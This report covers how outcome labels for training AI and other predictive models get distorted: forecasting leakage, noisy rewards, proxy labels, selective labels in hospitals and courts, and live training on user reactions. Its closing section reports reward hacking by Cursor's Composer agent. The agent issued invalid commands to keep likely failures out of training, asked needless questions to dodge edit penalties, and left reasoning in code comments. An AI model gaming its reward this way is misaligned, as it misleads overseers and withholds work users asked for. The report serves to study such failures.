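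A common check for leakage, where a model has already seen the outcomes it is asked to predict, compares its scores on events from before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison cannot settle whether leakage occurred. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after the models' training data ended. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors usually read as leakage. This happens because training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about the period a year later. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the exact cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes.

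Even a faint memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured forecasting error. Suppose a model would have given a 60% chance to an event that happened, but a half-remembered headline moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. Its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

### Which questions get an answer, and who decides it

Choosing questions because they already have an answer can reveal what the answer is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If researchers in 2024 collect only settled questions, this one can appear only if the answer is yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2036. A model could learn to answer such questions from the deadline alone. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions whose answer would be known by the time of collection, whether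 it was yes or no.

That remedy still favours events that end soon. *Future-as-Label* uses forecasts that look ahead from days to several weeks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks about the next day, which prevents leaks because the answer does not exist yet. Each evening it gives a model 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. It stores the forecasts, looks up the answers the following evening and only then updates the model. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve an answer in time. The training data therefore leaves out events that were postponed or reported late, as well as anything that takes longer than a day. A model could become very good at predicting tomorrow's temperatures and prices without learning much about whether a reform will work. Records of past decisions have a related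 gap, since they often show outcomes for only some cases.

Even after an event is over, a person or model must read the evidence correctly to establish what happened. Turtel and colleagues report no audit of their resolver. Bosse and colleagues audited a different resolver, which used three copies of a Gemini agent and another model to break ties. An expert checked 100 random questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have had no answer because the agreed source had not published the data. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

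Random errors of this size do limited harm. If a resolver reverses 2% of outcomes at random, the forecast that earns the most reward is 93.2% for a 95% event and 69.2% for a 70% event, so the model becomes slightly too cautious. A resolver that errs mostly in one direction is more worrying. If it records "no" whenever it finds no report, for instance, the model would learn to predict what gets reported. Bosse and colleagues saw a similar bias: their Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets at face value and never declared a question unanswerable.

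### How much can one outcome teach?

Unlike the answer to a sum, the outcome used to grade a forecast depends partly on luck, because each event happens only once. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 95% scores better than a forecast of 70% in seven cases out of ten. The 70% forecast does better on average only because the 95% forecast loses heavily in the other three, and that advantage takes many questions to show. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% needs about 340 independent questions before their lead over one who says 60% is twice the standard error.

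In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) isolated the effect of luck using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for approaching the true answer. A second was rewarded for approaching a random result, drawn by treating the true answer as a percentage chance, so that an answer of 30 became 100 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of answers right, the second averaged about 65% over repeated runs, and the third got about 67.5%. Training on random results was therefore usually worse than giving the model no information about the answer. Levy also trained models on real events with known results, and they ended up predicting 50% for every event.

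These failures have a more specific cause than luck alone. In a note from October 2026, Levy explains that the training divided each score by the group's standard deviation, and says that this weakens the results based on outcomes. For example, an event with a 70% chance might get two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 95%. After the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse −1, however large the difference between them. The exaggerated forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average score is +0.4 and training pushes the model towards exaggeration. Without the division, its average is −0.16 and training pushes the model away from exaggeration. Ye and colleagues prove a general version for questions with several possible answers, where the distortion can also make forecasts underconfident. In their experiments, the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed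 how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Levy's solution was to replace outcomes with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. A price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance, which is a much less noisy target than a single yes or no. A model with only 1.5 billion weights learned to match the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger commercial model. But Levy also tested the model against prices, which are a crowd's judgement, so the result shows that the model learned to imitate the market.

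Ye and colleagues get more training tasks from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates as news arrives. Their 1,028 events yield 3,965 forecasting tasks, and training on several dates worked better than training on one. But all the tasks for an event share one outcome, so if something unlikely happens, it counts against sensible forecasts on every date.

### Do the gains hold up?

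Several groups have now trained forecasting models this way, and the models improved on questions they had not seen. Mantic, whose work is the closest replication, trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions after gathering research for each one. On the Metaculus scale, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so knowing only how often such events happen was enough to get almost half of the final score. Training added 7 points with the research and 3 without it, which suggests that the quality of the evidence limits how much a model can learn from outcomes.

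Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model do its own searching during training. They used 2,113 Polymarket questions on which the crowd was still undecided, with a price between 10 and 90 cents. On 265 new questions the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of the best of four commercial models at 0.256, but behind the crowd at 0.189 and the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. The lead over the commercial model is far too small to establish with 265 questions. Training did improve calibration. When the models could see the market price, they all moved close to the crowd and none reliably beat it, so a forecaster with access to prices may look skilled while mostly copying them. *FutureWorld* does not block sites that show market prices.

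These results are consistent with each other if outcome training mainly corrects how models turn evidence into probabilities. That correction helps when a model starts out overconfident, but helps less when the model still needs to find information the crowd already has. However, Ye and colleagues find improvement in both gathering and interpreting evidence when they give one model's evidence to another to interpret.

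Most of these questions have two possible answers. Chandak and colleagues tried questions without a list of options, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and used a second model to check whether the answer matched the correct name. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence added very little reward. Adding a reward for being right cut this to about 4% and kept the probabilities as good. Giving accurate probabilities and being willing to propose an unlikely answer are separate goals, and the second matters more as a task becomes more open-ended.

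### Protein structures and weather records

Measurements can supply many more labels than news events can. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1971, researchers have deposited the shapes they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which now holds more than 200,000 structures. Each entry pairs a sequence with the positions of its atoms, so the archive biologists built for each other can also be used as training data, with the sequence as the question and the positions as the answer. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 on this archive.

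CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994, tests such systems. Experimenters give the organisers sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes. As with forecasts of future events, nobody can have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many amino acids are placed close to their measured positions. The contest can check predictions only for proteins that someone has managed to measure. Floppy proteins, which have no single shape, are hard to include.

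A protein's measured shape is partly an interpretation. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record a pattern of spots. The pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape, so they start from an approximate model and adjust it until it would produce the spots they recorded. To guard against forcing a fit, they set aside some of the spots, typically 5% to 10%, and check whether the finished model also predicts those. Even a model that fits well describes the protein packed in a crystal, often at very low temperature, and the protein may move differently in a cell.

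Models now influence the measurements too. Crystallographers often use an AlphaFold prediction as their starting point, so new entries in the archive are less independent of AlphaFold than older ones. The diffraction spots they set aside still protect against gross errors. AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from its own output. Its developers used a first version to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, then kept the confident parts and mixed them into the training data. The validity of these predicted labels depends on the experimental data that the first version learned from.

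Weather records depend on models even more openly. Stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave large gaps, particularly over the oceans and in earlier decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts fills them by running a physical model of the atmosphere and repeatedly correcting it towards the observations. The resulting dataset, ERA5, gives hourly temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities on a global grid. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then repeats the step to reach ten days. It was more accurate than the Centre's leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and lead time.

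The label in each training example is ERA5's estimate, including any errors from the physical model behind it. The estimate is close to the actual weather where observations are dense, but where they are sparse, or for quantities such as rainfall that the physical model represents less accurately, a system can score well by reproducing the estimate's errors. Comparing forecasts with readings from individual stations is a more direct test, although a thermometer on one hillside may not represent a grid square about 30 kilometres wide.

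### Feeding laboratory results back

An archive contains only what researchers chose to measure, but a laboratory that works with a model can make the measurements most useful for improving the model. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A protein language model, trained on natural sequences much as a text model is trained on text, helped to propose a first batch of altered enzymes. A robotic laboratory made them and measured their activity. The team then trained a small model on the measurements and used it to choose the next batch.

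After four rounds in four weeks, and testing fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, one enzyme was about 16 times as active in the desired reaction and another was about 26 times as active at neutral pH. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible variants with one amino acid changed and about 16 million with two changed, which is too many to test them all. Expert judgement could not easily have replaced the measurements, because nobody can tell from an enzyme's sequence how active it will be.

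This task is narrow, and its result is a number. That number is a proxy, because an enzyme that is active in a small laboratory test may not survive in animal feed or a factory. The procedure also keeps the variants with the highest readings, so it tends to select those whose activity was overestimated. Repeating the test on the selected variants corrects for this. Testing them under the conditions of use takes longer, and few loops of this kind include it.

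### How robots learn whether they succeeded

A robot's attempt at a task also ends in a physical result, but often no instrument measures it. Developers can collect examples for robots to copy by having a person steer a robot with a controller while the robot records camera images and motor commands. Film of people doing housework is cheaper and more varied, but it contains no motor commands, and a gripper can't do everything a hand can. Robots can also practise by themselves, but someone or something then has to tell the successes from the failures.

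Engineers can write a rule for one task, such as using a sensor to detect whether a drawer is open, but such rules break easily and don't carry over to other tasks. People can watch and score every attempt, but this is slow. A third option is to have a model watch video of each attempt and score it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well 22 such models score attempts and trained two of their own.

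Lee and colleagues first needed examples of failure, but Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, consists mostly of successes. They had language models write different instructions for the same videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, and added real failures from RoboArena, where people score robots' attempts at tasks. Without the made-up failures, the smaller of the team's two models had an average error of 1.45 points on a five-point scale, against 0.85 with them, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed.

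For the test, a person confirmed or rejected a proposed score for every example, and the team dropped the rejected examples, leaving 2,831 attempts. The team's larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robots, came eleventh at 0.91. The weakest model was off by an average of 1.61 points. Error also varied widely between settings. GPT-5's was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another. The human check makes the test more trustworthy, but the checker didn't score the attempts independently. Because the team dropped the rejected examples, the test may also contain fewer ambiguous attempts than a robot would meet in practice.

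Lee and colleagues then measured what these errors do to learning. In simulation, where the true result is known, they trained robots with graders of varying accuracy on three tasks. More accurate graders produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. They repeated the comparison with a real robot arm on two tasks, testing each trained version 20 times:

| Source of reward | Average error in the 22-model test | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
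|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Person watching | – | 75% | 90% |

The two graders' average errors differed by about a quarter of a point, and the corresponding success rates differed by 40 percentage points on the first task and 35 on the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that even small reward errors can matter. The order of the results supports them, but two graders and two tasks are too few to show how much success falls as error rises. With 20 trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B on the first task is only five successes, which could be due to chance.

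The average error also doesn't distinguish more harmful errors from less harmful ones. A grader that scores every attempt slightly too low leaves their order unchanged and may do little harm. Another grader could have the same average error but give full marks whenever the gripper hides the toy from the camera, which teaches the robot to hide the toy. To tell the two graders apart, a developer has to watch what the robot learns to do, which requires some of the human labour that the grader was supposed to save.

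## What do records of past outcomes leave out?

In hospital, court and bank records, somebody's earlier decision often determines whether an outcome is recorded, whereas an election has a result whether or not anyone tried to predict it. A hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Records of software fixes have the same gap, since only the patches that maintainers merge go on to run for months. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

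### Learning only from the tested patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic. Doctors test 200 of them and find 60 ill. Of the 800 they don't test, 40 are also ill, but nobody finds out. Someone who saw only the test results would estimate that 30% of patients are ill, while the true rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the gap with two probabilities. X is what the record says about a case before the decision, such as a patient's age and symptoms, Y is the outcome, here whether the patient is ill, and D = 1 means that somebody made the decision that reveals the outcome, here to test the patient. A developer usually wants P(Y | X), the chance of illness among all patients with certain characteristics. The records supply P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among those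 patients whom a doctor chose to test.

The two are equal if doctors in effect choose at random whom to test among patients whose records look alike. They differ when doctors act on something missing from the record, such as how unwell the patient looks. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't remove the difference. With 200,000 tested patients, the estimate would be more precise but still 30%.

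A model trained on the 200 tested patients will therefore raise too many alarms if a hospital uses it on everyone. Developers sometimes avoid discarding the other 800 by recording them as healthy, but the apparent rate of illness then drops to 6%, which is too low. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies what happens when doctors also test some groups less than others. Suppose the 1,000 patients are 500 men and 500 women, with 50 ill in each group. Doctors test 150 men and find 45 ill, but test only 50 women and find 15 ill. If the developer records everyone else as healthy, the recorded rate of illness is 9% for men and 3% for women. A model that learns this difference will recommend fewer tests for women, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the difference.

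Missing results also distort evaluation, even of a model trained on perfect data. A model that correctly put the average risk at 10% would seem to underestimate it threefold when checked against the tested patients. Suppose another model flags 54 of the 60 ill patients whom doctors found, but only 10 of the 40 they missed. It catches 90% of the recorded illness but only 64% of all illness. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decisions that the new system is supposed to improve. When the model disagrees with a doctor's decision not to test, there is usually no result to show which was right.

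### Proxies, and decisions that change the outcome

Missing outcomes, or selective labels, are easy to confuse with two other faults. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates the three with a diagram of how such records come about, which distinguishes the outcome people care about, Y*, from the recorded outcome, Y. With selective labels, some cases have no Y, though Y may be an excellent measure where it exists. If Y differs systematically from Y*, the label is a poor proxy, even if every case has one. The decision itself can also change the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. The record then shows only what happened after the actual decision, not what would have happened after a different one.

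A single record can have all three faults. Some American counties use models to help child-abuse hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The models predict whether a child will go into foster care. Foster care is only a proxy for danger, because a child may be at risk in a family that needs a different kind of help. The outcome is available only for the calls that staff investigated, and a social worker's visit may make the child safer.

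Health spending is a well-documented example of a bad proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Every patient had a cost on record, so the data did not suffer from selective labels.

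The program worked as a predictor of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients an average of $34,059. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the care programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and work, along with distrust and discrimination, may explain the difference. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

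They also trained new models that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year, 26.7% were. That is well below the simulated 46.5%, which came from comparing patients' actual health directly, not from a prediction. A count of conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only if somebody diagnoses it, and people who get less care probably get fewer diagnoses.

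To find such faults, Guerdan and colleagues recommend imagining a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asking what would still worry you. Even if spending were forecast perfectly, help would still go to the wrong patients. Giving the model more information doesn't necessarily help either, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common assumption that it does. Knowing that a person lives far from a hospital, for instance, might help a model predict low spending, but it doesn't indicate how much care the person needs.

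Past interventions can make outcome records misleading even when the label measures the right thing. Suppose 60 of 100 students with poor attendance would fail without tutoring. Their school tutors all 100, and only 20 fail. Of another 100 students who get no tutoring, 30 fail. A model trained on these results will predict a lower risk of failure for the first group. If the school then uses the model to decide who gets a tutor, it will take tutors away from the students they helped. The school needs to know each student's risk without tutoring, which nobody observed for the first group because all of them were tutored.

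Some decisions determine the outcome. If doctors expect that a patient in a coma won't recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the record seems to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes evaluating models for such cases with the usual measures of accuracy when the patient's outcome is certain. If treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether the patient would have recovered, experts estimate this instead, but no later event can show whether they are right.

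Deploying a model can bring both problems back. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models that determine whose outcomes are observed and also change how people behave. In one example, a range of models all accept only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore provides no information about the other type.

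An accurate prediction may also fail to improve any outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers should evaluate a prediction system as a change in policy, by measuring what happens to people after it is introduced. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advice based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect.

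### A heart model that ranked patients backwards

Selective labels can cause worse problems than a shifted average. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and includes heart attacks. Confirming it requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries. The training data came from emergency patients who had this procedure, and the label was whether they received a stent or bypass within ten days.

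The study measures ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test (65,854 emergency visits) had no such label, so Schubert and colleagues checked whether they had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days. For that outcome, the AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to give higher scores to patients in less danger.

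Their explanation is that some forms of the illness don't show on an ECG. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking. In each group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a hidden form of the illness, and in the second group another 200 have a form that the ECG reveals. Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG but few with a normal one. They choose those few mainly because of severe symptoms or a worrying blood test, information the model isn't given.

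| ECG | Patients tested | Ill among tested | Ill among untested | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (1,000 patients) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 of 900 (1%) | 5% |
| Abnormal (1,000 patients) | 900 | 225 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 25% |

A model that learns the tested patients' risks perfectly will predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. That prediction is correct for the tested patients but badly wrong for everyone else.

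Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation using records of about 17,000 patients in Chongqing, China. All had undergone catheterisation, and the records show which form of the illness, if any, each patient had. They trained a separate model for each form and applied it to the untested American patients. Models for three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the 10% of patients it rated most at risk, 5.7% had a cardiac event or died within 30 days, compared with 34.3% of the 10% it rated safest. A model for all forms together scored 0.517, little better than guessing.

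This pattern is hard to explain without something like their mechanism, but the size of the reversal is uncertain because both the patients and the outcome measured changed. Thirty-day events are an imperfect proxy for missed heart disease, a limitation stated in the study. The unstable-angina model also ranked *catheterised* patients in the wrong order on those events, with a score of 0.402, so selective testing of the American patients can't explain all of its failure.

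### Weighting, and borrowing the experts' knowledge

The standard correction gives more weight to tested patients of the kinds that doctors seldom test. If doctors test one in ten patients with a certain record, each tested patient counts as ten. This works if the record contains every reason for testing that is also related to the illness, an assumption that statisticians call missing at random. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the model's inputs left the AUROC among untested patients unchanged at 0.378. Weights based on the true chance of testing, including the doctors' extra information, raised it to 0.638, but a real hospital doesn't know that chance.

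Weighting also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested. If the chance is one in a thousand, each tested patient counts as a thousand, and one unusual result can dominate the estimate. Weighting can't help when the chance is zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the records can't show how they would have behaved if released. Chang and Wiens instead use a model to estimate the missing labels and then adjust them for how likely a test was. Their method is less sensitive to very small chances, but it can't provide information about kinds of patients who are never tested.

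De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling this gap with the experts' decisions. If call workers at a child-abuse hotline almost never investigate a certain kind of call, they presumably have good reason to think the child is safe. The method trains a model to predict the workers' decisions, which are available for every call. If the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5%, the method adds the call to the training data as a negative example. In experiments on the first report about each of 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, this made no overall difference to measured accuracy, probably because workers dismissed few calls so consistently. It helped much more when the team altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed most calls.

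The method assumes that experts who agree are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that experts can also agree because they share a mistake or prejudice, and that the records alone aren't enough to tell the difference. If every doctor believed that young women with chest pain don't have heart disease, the method would add those women to the data as healthy. Usually only one worker handled each call, so the study estimates whether a prediction draws on the decisions of many workers or just one or two. It also uses agreement to identify calls that workers consistently treat as serious even though the child does not end up in foster care. This made the model more precise on such calls, so the experts' decisions helped to correct for a poor proxy as well as for missing outcomes.

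### Comparing lenient and strict judges

A judge who grants bail releases the defendant until trial, and the court then learns whether the defendant returns. If the judge refuses, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this example to formalise the problem of missing outcomes in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They also proposed a way to use disagreements between judges to compare a model with them, without guessing the missing outcomes.

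The contraction method compares a model with human judges using only observed outcomes. It starts with the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes hidden. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 fail to return. The model ranks those 900 by risk, and of the 100 with the highest predicted risk, 30 failed to return. If the court had detained those 100 as well, 800 people would have gone free and 60 of them would have failed to return. If a stricter judge released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and 75 failed to return, the model would have done better at the same release rate.

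The comparison works only if the judges have similar defendants. If the court gives the lenient judge easier cases, the model looks better than it is. Contraction therefore suits courts that assign cases more or less at random. It can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and it is unreliable if that judge handled few cases. It also leaves that judge's 100 detainees in jail, even if the model would have released some of them.

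In a companion study, the same five researchers used differences between judges to simulate replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's rankings. In the simulation, crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jail population, or the jail population could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, but judges may have other aims that the model's label leaves out.

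### Admitting a range, or testing at random

When none of these assumptions is credible, an analyst can calculate the range of values consistent with the data alone. In the clinic, 60 patients are known to be ill and the status of 800 is unknown, so the true rate is between 6% and 86%. If untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested ones, which seems reasonable when doctors are trying to find illness, the upper limit drops to 30%. The range shows how much of a precise estimate comes from assumptions, but it may be too wide to train a model on or to choose between two models.

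A wide range is sometimes enough for a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) considers whether an existing algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without becoming less fair. For certain definitions of accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez can sometimes construct an algorithm that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. If outcomes are missing at random, their method gives a single answer instead of a range. These results are mathematical, and applications to real records are still in preparation.

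The range also shows what further information would be worth collecting. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range for the most severe losses and ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. The simplest way to collect missing outcomes is to test some patients at random. If the clinic tested a random 100 of the 800 patients whom doctors had not tested, it would expect to find about five ill. That result would put the overall rate at 10%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 15%, without any assumption about why doctors tested the others. Random testing also removes the cause of the reversed ranking. When Schubert and colleagues simulated random testing, a model trained on all forms of the illness ranked untested patients about as well as one trained only on the visible form.

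Random testing isn't always acceptable, because some tests could harm people. A clinic can offer blood tests to randomly chosen patients, but it can't justify catheterising patients who seem healthy, and a court can't release murder suspects to see what happens. Small random samples also contain few cases of a rare illness. Where direct tests are unacceptable, researchers have to rely on later events, as Schubert and colleagues did. Later events are a weaker proxy, but they provide an outcome for everyone.

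AI agents can create the same gap in their own training data. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an agent in which one component predicts how useful each possible action would be and blocks those with low scores. If it wrongly gives an action a low score, the agent never tries it, so the score never improves. Choosing randomly among the actions that pass doesn't solve this, because the blocked ones still have no chance of selection. Developers have to give every action some minimum chance. That is much easier in a training environment they can reset, where a bad action wastes only computing time, than in a hospital.

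## Can users' reactions to a deployed product serve as training data?

A company with a popular AI product can see what users do after almost every answer, so it avoids some of the gaps in hospital and court records. Users might press a thumbs-up button, copy the text, undo an edit or ask again in an annoyed tone. These reactions are cheap to collect and come from people trying to solve real problems, but they may not show whether an answer helped.

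Only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a finding cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Developers therefore also use implicit feedback, which is ordinary behaviour that they interpret as approval or disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this behaviour provides no clear negative examples. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have learned what they needed by reading it.

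### How Cursor retrains its model every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with its own AI models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, an autocomplete model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

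0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also considers the size of the suggestion. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement was fewer unwanted interruptions. Acceptance is a fairly valid label for this narrow task, because a programmer can read a few lines at a glance and usually knows what they were about to type.

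Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor adds live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

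Each cycle begins when Cursor releases a version of the model to users. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then retrains the model on these rewards, tests the new version to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because reactions to an older version may lead training to correct a behavior that the model no longer shows.

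The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public sets. Its description is also much shorter than theirs. These tasks are probably closer to ordinary work than the public ones, but a company of AI engineers may not notice changes that matter to a beginner.

Cursor also compares versions with A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports that:

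| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Because users were randomly assigned, a difference too large to be chance comes from the model rather than from who chose to use it. However, Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and 80% of edits stayed before, just under 82% would stay now. The test also measures edits and follow-up messages, the sort of signals Cursor trains on, so it is stronger evidence that training improved those signals than that it improved users' software. Some users may have been less annoyed simply because they waited less.

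### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer uses its tools by issuing commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. Training therefore penalized other failures but not invalid commands. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data and in effect created selective labels. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

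The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so a bad edit could bring a penalty but a clarifying question couldn't. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.4, so asking a question scores higher even if the request was clear. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline, but doesn't give the new formula. The correction has to be moderate, because a large penalty for questions would encourage the model to guess what a vague request means.

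Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply scores higher, while people trying to get work done will object. They add that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both of these cases it did not, and Cursor's own monitoring, rather than user complaints, revealed the drop in editing. They don't say how Cursor discovered the broken commands.

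Monitoring can also catch reward hacking in simulations. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor as saying that its monitoring tools found reward hacking in a later model's training on synthetic tasks. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such habits.

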